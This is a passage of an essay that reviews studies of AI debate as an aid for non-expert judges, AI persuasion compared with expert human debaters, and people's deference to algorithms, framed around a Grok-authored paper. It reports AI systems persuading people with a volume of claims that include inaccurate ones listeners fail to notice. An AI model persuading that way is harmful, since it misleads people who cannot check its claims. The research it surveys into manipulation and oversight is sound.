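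The evidence on climate is more limited. The June 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims only on AI judges, using 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored 80 per cent. In a revised version presented at NeurIPS 2025, which covers COVID-19 and climate change, Rahman and colleagues estimated debate's advantage over a single adviser at 4 to 10 per cent. The figure for COVID-19 was 10 per cent, so the advantage on climate claims was probably nearer the lower end.

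### Persuasion without an opponent

Most people talk to one chatbot at a time, and chatbots have become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the studies of political opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

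The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters raised it by about 8 points more, although they had helped choose the topics and received an average of eight hours' paid preparation. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, their figure rose to nearly 10. In a separate study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers who knew the charity.

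The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote about 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

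People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, which is close to what Messeri and Crockett mean by an illusion of understanding.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm or good, though nobody in this study had repeated conversations over many months.

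*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports earlier experiments that also found that AI systems persuade people mainly through facts and evidence. This is encouraging if the facts are right, but less so for a text like the Grok paper, which fills 16 pages with figures and references that few readers could check. Reading a paper is also different from having a conversation, and none of these experiments tested whether the Grok paper changed anyone's mind.

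Hackenburg and colleagues also measured something different from what Rahman and colleagues measured. There is often no agreed answer about whether people should support a policy, so someone who becomes more persuaded has not necessarily made a mistake. Nobody argued the other side, either. In a debate, both AI systems can produce claims equally fast, so neither would gain an advantage from speed, but the judge would have twice as much to check.

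### Whether people defer to a machine as such

Part of the worry about the Grok paper is that people will believe a claim because a machine made it. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found some support for this in 2019. In experiments on estimates and forecasts, lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. But Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. People seem willing to defer to a machine until they see it make a mistake, and readers of a single paper may never see one.

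Those experiments used numerical advice, and arguments may work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Together with their own results, this suggests that the content of an AI's argument influences people more than the label. Grok's name may have helped the paper get attention without making readers more likely to believe it.

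Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that people with mainstream views may be more easily misled than sceptics. Among judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue for the wrong one, 61 per cent of the sceptics kept their answer, compared with 40 per cent of those with mainstream views, though each group had only about 70 such sessions. People who usually accept scientific consensus may be quicker to trust a source that cites studies, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

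### When an AI participant helps

Suppose the water authority asks two AI systems to argue for and against the rainfall projection, and the opponent says the gauges miss wind-blown snow. An official with no training in hydrology cannot work out how much snow is missing, but she can ask whether the gauges have shields and send someone to look. The opponent has helped her by pointing to a fact she can check without trusting either AI.

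If the two systems instead disagree about whether a network trained on past storms will work in the 2060s, she can only compare two fluent arguments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were wrong three times in ten about claims that experts had already labelled using published research. She has little reason to expect to do better on a question that climate scientists haven't settled. She would still need someone who understands the model and can answer her questions about it.

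A reader relying on only one AI system needs to know how often it is right about questions like hers. She can't learn that from a chatbot's name on a paper, and without the prompts she can't tell whose opinion she is reading.
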